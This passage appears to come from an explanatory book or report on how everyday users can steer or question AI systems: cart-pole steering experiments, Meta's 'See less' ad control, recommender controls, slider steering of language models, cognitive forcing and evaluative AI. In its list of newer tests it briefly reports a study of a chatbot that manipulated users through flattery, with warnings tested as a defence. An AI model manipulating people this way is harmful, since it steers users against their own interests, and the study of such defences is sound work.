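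In one experiment, most pairs of players learned to steer an AI to some degree within half an hour without any explanation. Some did so despite having a false belief about how their controls worked. But the players could see the result of each move within seconds. Social media controls rarely give such quick feedback, and a test of one of Meta's controls found no clear effect.

### Direct manipulation

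The idea that people can control a complicated system without technical knowledge is older than today's AI. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman studied programs that people particularly enjoyed using and called what they had in common direct manipulation. Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay (2024) list the four principles he published in 1983:

- The object that people care about stays visible.
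- People act on it by moving it, selecting it or pressing labelled buttons, instead of typing commands.
- Actions are quick, small and reversible, and people see their effects immediately.
- People can start with very little knowledge and learn more as they go.

Dragging a file to the bin on a computer screen follows all four. The file is visible, the person moves it, and anyone who drops the wrong file can see the mistake and take the file out again. To delete a file by typing, the person would have to remember the command and the file's exact name.

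According to *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, a paper from the same decade, users of a system of this kind need expertise in the task but only minimal knowledge of computing. That suits everyday users, who know which videos they are tired of even if they know nothing about the recommender's model.

Chatbots have partly reversed this development, because people again have to put what they want into words. Faraji et al. (2025), in *Designing Effective LLM-Assisted Interfaces for Curriculum Development*, argue that the difficulties of writing prompts closely resemble those that led designers to move from typed commands to direct manipulation in the 1980s.

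Giving people more control means they have to do more of the work. *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga and Dodge, 2023) compares wiping your mouth with a napkin to pressing a button on a machine that wipes it for you. With the napkin, you choose the direction and how long to wipe, but you have to do the wiping. The aim of steering an AI is to get some of that choice back while the AI still does most of the work.

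### A pole, a cart and two circles

Boulard and colleagues, who think everyday users don't engage with explanations, tested whether people could steer an AI without explanations. In their game, a pole stands on a cart, and an AI moves the cart left and right to keep the pole from falling. The researchers had not fully trained the AI, so it sometimes drove the cart off the screen.

The players' own goal was to get the cart through a series of gates, as in slalom skiing, passing to the right of each blue gate and to the left of each red one. They could steer it only by moving and resizing two circles on the screen, which pulled on the cart. Bigger or closer circles pulled harder.

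Forty-four people played in 22 pairs. One player in each pair controlled the circles but couldn't see the gates. The other, on a video call, could see the gates and the score but had no controls. They had to talk to each other to play, which let the researchers hear what the players thought was going on.

The researchers showed the player at the controls which keys to press, but didn't explain what the AI was trying to do or how the circles affected the cart. They told half the pairs that an AI was controlling the cart. Each pair watched three games in which the circles stayed still, then had 30 minutes to play, including any pauses to talk. The first level had four gates, and later levels had eight and twelve, with slopes, wind and bumps. A pair had to win three games in a row to move up a level.

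### How the circles steer the cart

At each step, the software pushes the cart left or right. The AI model gives each direction a score, which is higher for the push that better balances the pole. The circles give each direction a second score, based on their size, their distance from the cart and the cart's speed. The software multiplies the two scores for each direction and picks the direction with the larger product. About one in seven steps is random instead, according to the game's logs.

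The numbers below are invented. The right circle is somewhat bigger than the left one in the first two rows and far bigger in the last.

| Situation | Left (model × circles) | Right (model × circles) | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole upright | 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 | 0.45 × 2 = 0.90 | Right, towards the bigger circle |
| Pole leaning left | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 | Left, away from the bigger circle |
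| Pole leaning left, enormous right circle | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 | Right, and the pole falls |

In the first row, the model only slightly favors left, so the circles can override it. The push to the right makes the pole lean left. The cart then has to move left to get back under the pole, so in the second row the model strongly favors left and the circles can't override it.

The rule therefore gives players the most influence when the AI has little reason to prefer either direction, and the least when the pole is about to fall. But the last row shows that this protection has a limit. The researchers tested stationary circles of different sizes, ten times each. With large circles, the pole fell every time. With small circles or none, the cart always left the screen. Medium circles kept the game going longest.

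### How well the teams did

Boulard and colleagues report that 14 of the 22 teams reached a "good level", based on the average number of gates a team passed in a row before the pole fell or the cart left the screen.

| Level | Teams | Gates passed | Average gates in a row | Average minutes of play | Steps on which the circles overrode the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 26–47% | 0.3–0.8 | 13 | 11% |
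| Intermediate | 6 | 54–70% | 1.2–2.4 | 12 | 9% |
| High | 8 | 79–92% | 3.7–11.3 | 21 | 8% |

The table covers 21 teams because the researchers lost the log for one other team. The 14 successful teams are the intermediate and high groups combined.

Steering more didn't make teams more successful. The best team's player set the circles to a suitable size and mostly let the cart swing between the gates by itself, and the circles overrode the model on only 5% of steps. Another strong team kept a circle on each side of the cart and moved both to guide it across the screen, overriding the model on 15% of steps. A weak team had the highest rate, at 18%.

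The high-level teams also spent more time playing. Practice may have helped them, but teams that were doing badly may also have paused more often to work out what was wrong.

### A false belief that worked

The circles attract the cart, but many players concluded that the circles pushed it away. One player compared them to repelling magnets. The player whose team passed the most gates, 103, enlarged a circle "to move the car away".

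The first two rows of the worked example show how people could get this wrong and still play well. A bigger circle on the right first pulls the cart right, but this tips the pole left, and the AI then drives the cart left to catch the pole. The player sees the cart end up further from the circle. A player can use the rule "make the right circle bigger and the cart goes left" to play well while misunderstanding why it works.

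The belief would stop working for the player wherever the AI's correction failed. If the cart isn't moving left fast enough, a player who thinks the right circle repels it will make that circle bigger, and at some point the pull becomes too strong for the AI to correct, as in the last row of the example. If the researchers took away the pole, the AI would have nothing to balance, and a bigger right circle would bring the cart closer.

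Ana had a similar problem in the playground, where her rule about debt fitted every case she had tried but would have misled her friend. Operational understanding is reliable only in conditions like those in which people acquired it, and they may not notice when the conditions change. In the cart game, teams won 4 of the 15 games they played right after a win that moved them up a level, compared with 21 of the 48 they played right after other wins. The higher levels were harder anyway, so the difference doesn't prove that the players' rules had stopped working, but some players may have needed new ones.

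Boulard and colleagues argue that the true explanation of the circles is complicated and might have confused people. They think the most valuable explanation is one people can use, even if it isn't accurate. That seems right for a game. With a system that can do harm, people also need to know when their rule will stop working, and they don't learn that by finding the rule through trial and error.

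### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment can't show that steering works better than explaining, because no group received an explanation. A one-sentence explanation, such as "A bigger circle usually sends the cart the other way, but a very big one makes the pole fall", might have saved the low-level teams a lot of time, or it might have made no difference.

It is also unclear how much of the score came from steering. The average number of gates in a row is roughly the number passed divided by the number missed, so a team reached the intermediate level by passing just over half of its gates. One of the 14 successful teams passed 19 of 35, or 54%. The researchers didn't measure how many gates the cart would have passed if nobody had touched the circles, but it would certainly have passed some. One low-level team passed 12 gates in its first attempt before changing anything, half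 of all the gates it passed in the session.

The claim that players understood the system is even weaker. Boulard and colleagues write that 20 of the 22 players at the controls gained an operational understanding sufficient for their goals. But the figure appears to come from interviews in which 20 players said they felt they had an effect on the cart. Seven teams passed fewer than half of their gates, and at least five of those 20 players were on these teams. They could tell that the circles did something, but hadn't learned to use them well.

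The players were younger and more comfortable with technology than everyday users in general. All were under 45. Nobody gave their own technical skill the lowest rating, and only four gave it the second lowest. One of those four operated the controls for the best team, so modest technical skill did not hold that player back, but the study included nobody who found technology really difficult.

Knowing about the AI made no visible difference to how well teams played. Boulard and colleagues suggest that players were too busy steering to think about it. Most of the 22 informed players forgot about the AI during the game, though the researchers report the number as 15 in one place and 21 in another. This is a reason for some caution, because people who forget that a system acts on its own may be slower to notice when it does something they didn't ask for.

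Boulard and colleagues suggest keeping explanations and adding controls. Steering the system would teach people how to get what they want, and explanations would cover what the system is for and how it uses their data.

### Where steering is possible

The cart game was close to ideal for learning to steer. The cart moved along a single line, the effects appeared within seconds, the score showed whether the steering was working, and mistakes did no harm. Boulard and colleagues recommend most of these features to designers. They also acknowledge that it is harder to show people the possible actions in medical diagnosis or with a language model, where there is no screen edge to steer away from.

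There are also systems that users shouldn't be able to steer. A recommender is supposed to serve its user's tastes, so there is little reason to stop her from changing what it does. But the bank's model is supposed to estimate whether Ana will repay, so she can't be allowed to adjust the estimate herself. Adenuga and Dodge describe a similar conflict in an imaginary taxi app. Letting drivers refuse passengers gives drivers more control but passengers less, and people in remote places may wait a long time for a ride. Someone in Ana's position needs a way to correct the facts or contest the decision, and an explanation can help with both.

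### A test of Meta's "See less"

Everyday users most often get controls over recommenders and online advertising. Facebook, for example, lets people choose to see less of an advertising topic. The company promises that they "won't get as many ads about that topic" and that advertisers can't target them based on an interest in it.

Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested the promise with 201 Facebook users. They assigned each person either parenting or body weight control, two topics that can distress some people, for example those who have lost a pregnancy or had an eating disorder. Participants shared the ads in their feeds in three rounds, about a week apart. In the second round, the researchers asked a randomly chosen half to mark "See less" for their topic, and 74 people did so. The researchers rated how closely each of the 3,868 ads matched the person's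 topic, counting a partial match as half an ad.

| Topic and group | Matching ads before | Matching ads a week after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% | −2.4 |
| Parenting, no action | 13.0% | 19.1% | +6.1 |
| Body weight, "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% | +7.6 |
| Body weight, no action | 2.9% | 16.1% | +13.2 |

People who marked "See less" for body weight still saw three times as many matching ads as before, partly because the researchers had asked participants to visit the websites of advertisers such as WeightWatchers and Pampers, which report visits to Meta. The researchers did this because most participants had seen no ads on their topic at first. The test was demanding but realistic, since people who want to avoid a topic may still visit a related website.

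For both topics, the share of matching ads changed more favourably in the "See less" group, by 8.5 percentage points for parenting and 5.6 for body weight. Neither difference was statistically significant. Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, but their results are also compatible with a modest benefit. They collected at most 22 ads from each person, so each person's share is very imprecise. The safest conclusion is that "See less" doesn't reliably do what its name suggests.

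The control may have worked least well for the people most likely to need it. Among those who marked "See less" for parenting, the share of parenting ads rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for women aged 25 to 45 and fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for everyone else. The evidence for this difference is weak after correcting for the number of tests, and the researchers found no such difference for body weight.

Castleman and Korolova suspect that the control now has much less influence over the system. It blocks categories of interest, which advertisers used to choose themselves. Meta now encourages advertisers to let its AI find an audience from people's behaviour, so there may be no category for the control to block. The researchers couldn't see which ads Meta had targeted this way. But 67% of the ads for local businesses and services had an explanation that mentioned only general facts, such as the person's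 age and country, which is what the researchers would expect if an AI had chosen the audience.

In the cart game, the circles were part of the calculation at every step. A "See less" button can have much less effect on what people see, and nothing on the screen shows the difference.

### Why trial and error works badly on a feed

Facebook users could in principle find out for themselves whether "See less" works, just as the players learned about the circles. But the evidence in a feed is very noisy. Suppose that 13% of a person's ads are about parenting and that the control works well, cutting this to 6.5%. The chance of seeing at least one parenting ad among the next 20 is:

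- without the control: 1 − 0.87²⁰ ≈ 94%
- with the control: 1 − 0.935²⁰ ≈ 74%

With a control that works, three out of four people would still see an ad they had asked to avoid, and many would reasonably conclude that it does nothing. With a useless control, 6% would see no such ads and might conclude that it works perfectly. A user would have to count hundreds of ads to tell the difference, and the company could change its system in the meantime.

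People may also be content with a control that does nothing. Adenuga and Dodge cite a study in which social media users were more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. They compare controls that don't work to the buttons at some pedestrian crossings, and think they might be acceptable when little is at stake, but only in addition to controls that work. If people can't tell whether a control works and like it anyway, a company has little incentive to fix a broken one, and satisfaction ratings are weak evidence of whether people are steering the system.

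### Wanting controls and using them

People say they want to correct AI systems. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), ran two experiments in which 180 people each reviewed a model that sorted emails by whether they were about hockey or baseball. The model was right about 76% of the time in the first experiment and 94% in the second. Some participants saw the three words that had most influenced the model. Some could correct its answers, and others could tell it which words to look for.

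Participants rated the importance of being able to give feedback at 6.4 out of 7 for the weaker model and 6.3 for the better one. Explanations did not significantly change these ratings. With the weaker model, explanations made people more frustrated because they exposed its poor reasoning, while being able to give feedback made people less frustrated.

When the researchers later applied each person's suggested words to the weaker model, its accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.2% on average, while simple corrections raised it to 83.6%. The improvement was about the same whether or not people had seen explanations, so people who knew what the emails were about could improve the model without seeing how it worked. The stronger model improved by only about one percentage point, since it had fewer mistakes to fix.

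People's expectations were less accurate. Of the 60 people who gave the weaker model no feedback, 53% expected it to get right an email it had previously got wrong. Several thought that such systems learn from their mistakes automatically, a belief that would give them little reason to use a control.

Smith-Renner and colleagues point out that their results don't show how often people would give feedback in practice. Evidence on that is scattered. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American adults. About 56% knew about YouTube's "Not interested" button, and about 83% of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations had used it. If these shares hold for everyone who gets unwanted recommendations, a little under half have used the button:

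0.56 × 0.83 ≈ 0.46

That is far more than the one in ten Blendle users who opened a reason. But the YouTube figure relies on people's memories and counts anyone who has ever used the button, while Blendle logged what people did over 24 days. The button also appeals mainly to people who already have a complaint, and it is meant to address that complaint.

Other controls get much less use. Adoption of Instagram's "Take a Break" reminders was 1.8%, according to internal Meta documents shown to jurors and reported by SBS. The reminders limit time on the app rather than change recommendations, and teenagers may not want them, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people would use a control that improved their feed. In *Beyond Centralization* (2026), people using a recommender over 53 days changed its settings 248 times, or fewer than five times a day across all users, and asked it at least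 79 times not to recommend something. A few enthusiasts could have made most of the settings changes.

### Knowing what to ask for

Even a working control is of little use to people who don't know what they want to change. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) makes this objection to most recommender controls. Someone may feel that her feed has become dull but be unable to name a topic she wants more or less of.

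Letting people describe what they want in their own words helps those who have at least a rough idea of it. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), people could tell a film recommender what they wanted, from a general mood to something very specific. They found it easier to control than a recommender based only on their past ratings, and were more satisfied with the results. But the researchers had given them eight minutes to look for ideal films, so they started with a goal, which people who open an app to pass the time often don't have.

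Instagram's "Your Algorithm" instead shows people a list of topics the system associates with them, and lets them remove the wrong ones and add others. Language models produce the topics by describing groups of posts in ordinary words, such as "men's fashion". The list is both an explanation and a control, so people can act on it immediately. It might have suited Isaad, who complained in the heating study about information that led to no action.

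The feature began with short videos in December 2025 and later reached the main feed. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Instagram was testing ways to open it from within the feed, including buttons under individual videos. That should help with the problem of hidden menus. But the company still decides what people can steer. In *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, Bell (2026) reported being unable to use the feature to get more posts from accounts they follow.

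### Sliders for a language model

Researchers are also applying direct manipulation to language models. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool that suggests ways to change a text. The model first writes 30 versions. Software then looks for the main ways the model's internal numbers differ between versions, and a second language model gives each difference a short name, such as "Formality" or "Urgency". Each difference becomes a slider. Moving the slider shifts the internal numbers in that direction while the model writes the text again. Users don't need to understand how this works, because they can compare the new text with the old one and move the slider back.

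Sixteen people revised five texts with the sliders and the same five by writing prompts. With the sliders, they took an average of 3.2 minutes per text instead of 5.7, and their median rating of mental demand was 2 out of 7 instead of 5. They felt equally successful with both. All 16 said the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. One wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but didn't know how to describe that until a slider called "Dissonance" appeared.

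Participants disagreed about whether each slider changed only what its label described. Making a message more formal, for example, might also change something else. Most participants checked for this with a view that highlighted the changes. That works for a short message, but unwanted changes would be harder to spot in a long report.

All 16 participants had experience writing prompts, and 13 used AI for writing every day, yet they found prompting much more work than using sliders. Beginners might gain even more from sliders. But only the participants judged the finished texts, so the study doesn't show that texts made with sliders were as good as those made with prompts. It also compared sliders alone with prompts alone, whereas the full tool offers both, and five of the 16 preferred prompting.

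In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (Ziegler, Cao and colleagues, 2026), eighteen people who work with maps, mostly data journalists, made interactive maps with a tool that let them edit by prompt or directly through menus, buttons and sliders. They made only 6.14% of their edits by prompt, mainly when the work was repetitive or they couldn't find the right control. With the visible controls, they could see what they could change, and working in small steps made it easier to check that each change was right.

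One prompt can replace many clicks, so that percentage may understate how much prompts contributed to the finished maps. The participants also knew a lot about maps, and half were experienced programmers. They could tell at a glance whether an edit had worked, as the players could with the cart.

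## Does it help to withhold the AI's answer or delay it?

Designers can delay an AI's answer or withhold it without changing how the AI behaves. Without an answer to accept, people may think harder and make more use of the evidence. Delaying the answer has reduced overreliance in some experiments, but people didn't always make better decisions overall. Showing evidence instead of an answer helped people judge house prices, but a newer experiment with word puzzles found no gain in accuracy.

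### Three ways to delay an answer

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a compulsory pause can interrupt a hasty decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people from Mechanical Turk photographs of meals and asked them to cut the carbohydrates by choosing an ingredient to remove and then a replacement with a similar flavour, from about ten options each time. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals because the AI had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

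Some people saw the advice immediately, with figures for how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. Three forcing designs held back both the advice and the figures:

- People had to click a button to see them.
- People had to give their own answer first, and could then change it.
- People had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

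The button differs from Blendle's icon, which hid only the reasons. The three designs gave similar results, so the table combines them.

| Result | No AI | Advice at once | Advice delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI on both choices | – | 30% | 26% |
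| All meals: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The delay clearly reduced overreliance on the first choice, although people still did much worse than those who never saw the bad advice. Overreliance on the whole decision fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance.

Delaying the advice hardly changed accuracy over all the meals. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with delayed advice. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the gain on meals where it was wrong.

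Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but this is true only in a weak sense. People rated their trust in the AI at 3.72 out of 5 with delayed advice and 3.91 with immediate advice, and their wish to use the system often at 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was statistically significant, though people did find the delayed versions more complex. The researchers base their claim on a correlation: the less people trusted or liked a system, the better they did when the AI was wrong. That may be because sceptical people reject more bad advice whatever the design.

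The benefits also depended on how much people enjoy thinking hard, which the researchers measured with a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, the half who enjoyed it more got both choices right 11% of the time with delayed advice, up from 2%. The other half went from 3% to 6%, which may be chance. But both halves got much better at the first choice, so the delay also helped people who don't enjoy thinking hard. Oddly, people who enjoy thinking hard liked the delay less than the others did.

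### More thinking, but not more reading

People who resist bad advice may have read the explanation carefully, or may just have relied more on what they already knew. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, distinguished these possibilities by testing what people learned. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat. Three questions depended on each nutrition fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat. Participants answered one before getting help, one with the AI's help and one afterwards. Anyone who had taken in the explanation should have done better on the last question than on the first.

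The table shows the average improvement as a share of the maximum possible. The last column covers facts for which the same people got no help and learned only whether their answers were right.

| What the AI showed | People | Learning with help | Learning without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 251 | 21% | 19% |
| Answer and explanation, after people gave their own answer | 268 | 12% | 16% |
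| Explanation only | 221 | 34% | 14% |

Only the explanation without an answer clearly improved learning, and a repeat with 270 other people confirmed this. All three designs improved people's answers to the question they were working on, but in the first two, people could get that benefit by copying the AI.

The second row matters most for cognitive forcing. Making people answer first reduces overreliance, but apparently doesn't make them absorb the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest it may work by making people reflect on their own knowledge. The drop-out experiment fits this, since everyone answered first and people still tended to move on quickly.

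The test of the explanation-only design was easy, because once people knew that avocados are fatty, they needed only one more step to pick the meal with the avocado. The AI was also always right, so the experiment can't show what people do with a misleading explanation. Arrows on the screen, which may have drawn people's attention, pointed to the explanation in this design but to the answer in the others.

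People who got no AI advice learned about as much when they answered alone, found out whether they were right and then read the same explanation. This works well for teaching, but people making real decisions often don't get that feedback.

### Bluster and Prudence

Miller, whose survey of the research on engagement helped start the claim that people ignore explanations, thinks cognitive forcing doesn't go far enough. Miller imagines two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Cognitive forcing still works like Bluster, except that it pauses before giving its opinion. Miller calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI, and the argument for it has two premises.

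First, recommendations take control away from the person. When a tool recommends one option, the evidence it gives is about that option. Someone who prefers a different one can at best find out why the tool ranked it lower, not what its advantages are. There is some evidence that people become more passive with such tools. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which overreliance grew as people kept using an AI that gave recommendations, over both short and longer periods.

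Miller also reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster. But the names bias the question, and Blendle's users show that stated preferences can be a poor guide to behaviour.

The second premise is that recommendations don't fit how people make decisions. People notice something that needs explaining, think of possible explanations, look for evidence for and against each, and settle on one until they learn something new. A doctor who sees a rash wants to know its cause. An explained recommendation means she must also work out why the AI said "eczema", and may fix her attention on that one diagnosis. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it. Those who kept an open mind did little better than those who clung to their first idea.

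If both premises hold, a tool should help people narrow down the options, show evidence for and against any option they want to examine, and leave the choice to them. The second premise is weaker for everyday users, because much of the research behind it studied experts. A patient with a rash, unlike a doctor, may not be able to think of possible causes. A tool can suggest a few likely ones, as Miller proposes, but it then makes part of the decision by choosing which causes to list.

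### Repair or replace?

Suppose Ana's eight-year-old washing machine stops draining. A repair costs €180 and a new machine €450. A recommendation app might tell her to replace it, because machines of that age often break down again soon after a repair. That reason is sensible on average, but Ana lives alone and washes once a week, so her machine has had little wear. She may think of this objection herself, but she still has no evidence in favour of repairing, so she can't tell whether the objection is enough to change the decision.

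An evaluative app would let her start from the option she prefers. If she chose "repair", it would show one point in favour, that the fault is only in the pump, and one against, that the machine is old. She could then discount the machine's age and look at the case for replacing it. This would take her longer, and the app wouldn't recommend an option if she just wanted to know what to do.

The app could measure each piece of evidence by its weight:

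weight of evidence = log₂ (how common the evidence is when the hypothesis is true ÷ how common it is when the hypothesis is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. With logarithms to base 2, each positive point doubles the odds and each negative point halves them. In this example, the hypothesis is that the repaired machine will last two more years. The records are invented.

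| Evidence | Among machines that lasted | Among machines that didn't | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump was faulty | 60% | 15% | log₂ 4 = +2 |
| The machine was at least eight years old | 30% | 60% | log₂ ½ = −1 |
| Total | | | +1 |

If half of all repaired machines last two more years, the odds start at 1 to 1. A total of +1 doubles them to 2 to 1, a 67% chance. If Ana ignores the machine's age because she hardly uses it, the total is +2 and the chance rises to 80%. Adding the weights assumes that the two facts are otherwise unrelated, so the sum could be misleading if, for example, pumps fail more often in old machines.

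### Testing it on house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this approach on 302 people from Prolific. Participants saw six facts about each of 12 houses, such as its age and location, and said how likely its price was to be low, medium or high. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

One group saw the AI's answer and the weights of evidence for it. Another saw the same weights but not the answer. The third saw the weights for all three prices, also without the answer.

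| Measure | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is better when people are confident in their right answers and unsure of their wrong ones. The group with evidence for all three prices scored significantly better than the other two groups. But all three groups averaged worse than 0.25, the score someone would get by giving every answer a 50% chance. This was probably because people were too confident.

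Showing evidence for every price instead of giving the AI's answer cut overreliance by 20.6 percentage points and raised underreliance by 6.6. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. In 100 decisions with an AI that is right half the time, people would follow about 10 fewer wrong answers and reject about 3 more right ones. If the same rates held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would follow about 2 fewer wrong answers and reject about 6 more right ones. The two effects would balance if the AI were right about 76% of the time. People might behave differently with a more accurate AI, but using one that was wrong half the time made the case for withholding its answer look unusually strong.

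The group that saw the AI's evidence but not its answer rejected far more good advice. Le and colleagues found a likely reason when they asked 95 other people to explain their choices. People often couldn't tell which price the evidence supported, so they ignored it and used the facts about the house. The nutrition explanations didn't have this problem because each pointed fairly directly to a meal.

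People who saw evidence for all three prices mentioned the evidence more often in their reasons. That is encouraging, but it also meant that bad evidence could mislead them. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone chose medium, but the price was high.

### Newer tests

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested five designs on 290 people from Britain. Participants decided whether a particular theme connected some of the words in a set of 16. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, one of which had no AI. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while those who got only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds. Times may have been so similar in the house-price experiment because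 everyone there had evidence to look at.

Benk and Miller argue that accuracy alone doesn't show differences in how people decide. Two people can be right equally often even if one sees themes that aren't there and the other misses real ones. People who got a recommendation needed less evidence than people without AI before saying a theme was present. People who got only evidence didn't differ significantly from people without AI. The difference matters when one kind of mistake is worse, such as accusing an innocent person. But people without AI were very cautious about saying they saw a theme, so needing a little less evidence wasn't necessarily a fault.

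Other experiments show that extra effort doesn't reliably help:

- *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings on 150 people planning a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example through flattery. Without warnings, people followed its steering 71.7% of the time. A warning at the right moment cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not clearly different from either. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.
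- Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking what a plan took for granted reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, although people thought it was more helpful. Asking both questions had no advantage over asking the better one.
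- *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. People finding shortest routes or correcting spelling relied less on wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but a full explanation worked better still.

A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), still lists cognitive forcing among the methods that help people rely on AI appropriately. The newer results are largely consistent with this, but they show that the particular question or delay matters. None of the newer studies tested evaluative AI in a chatbot. The closest is the exam study by Palod and colleagues, in which arguments for and against an answer had no clear effect, but participants could still see the answer.

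### Which everyday decisions suit it?

Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, made by someone who is accountable for them and has time to explore. Most everyday uses of AI don't meet these conditions. For example, a 30-second delay before each of Blendle's 25 daily articles would have made a reader wait 12.5 minutes a day to avoid an occasional dull article.

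Some everyday decisions do qualify, such as choosing a mortgage or deciding whether to have an operation. Ana's loan is a less obvious case because the bank makes that decision. But she has to decide whether to challenge the refusal, and she could use evidence for and against doing so. For example, she could compare the dates of the late payments in the bank's records with her own statements.

Even for suitable decisions, people have to be willing to use the tool. Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and doesn't expect evaluative AI to take less effort. Proponents hope that people will engage more when they control what they look at. That is plausible, but the house-price and puzzle experiments paid their participants, so the results can't show whether anyone would choose to use such a tool.

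Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that, on the cost-benefit account, cognitive forcing changes the effort of engaging with the AI. Participants in an experiment have to accept this, but an everyday user can switch to a chatbot that answers immediately.

Professionals have more knowledge to help them judge the evidence. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following a Norwegian team whose AI estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy from a short video. Three clinicians tried it on nine babies, seeing each estimate only after they had decided on further treatment. They came to trust the AI once a simple graph let them check its estimates against their own assessments. A parent watching the same video may have no assessment of their own to compare with the AI's.

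Buçinca and colleagues propose using the most demanding designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For example, a chatbot could give a shop's opening hours immediately but ask for the user's own view before advising on a mortgage. Sorting questions by their stakes is fairly easy, but people most need the interruption when the AI is confidently wrong, and it is much harder to predict which answers are wrong.
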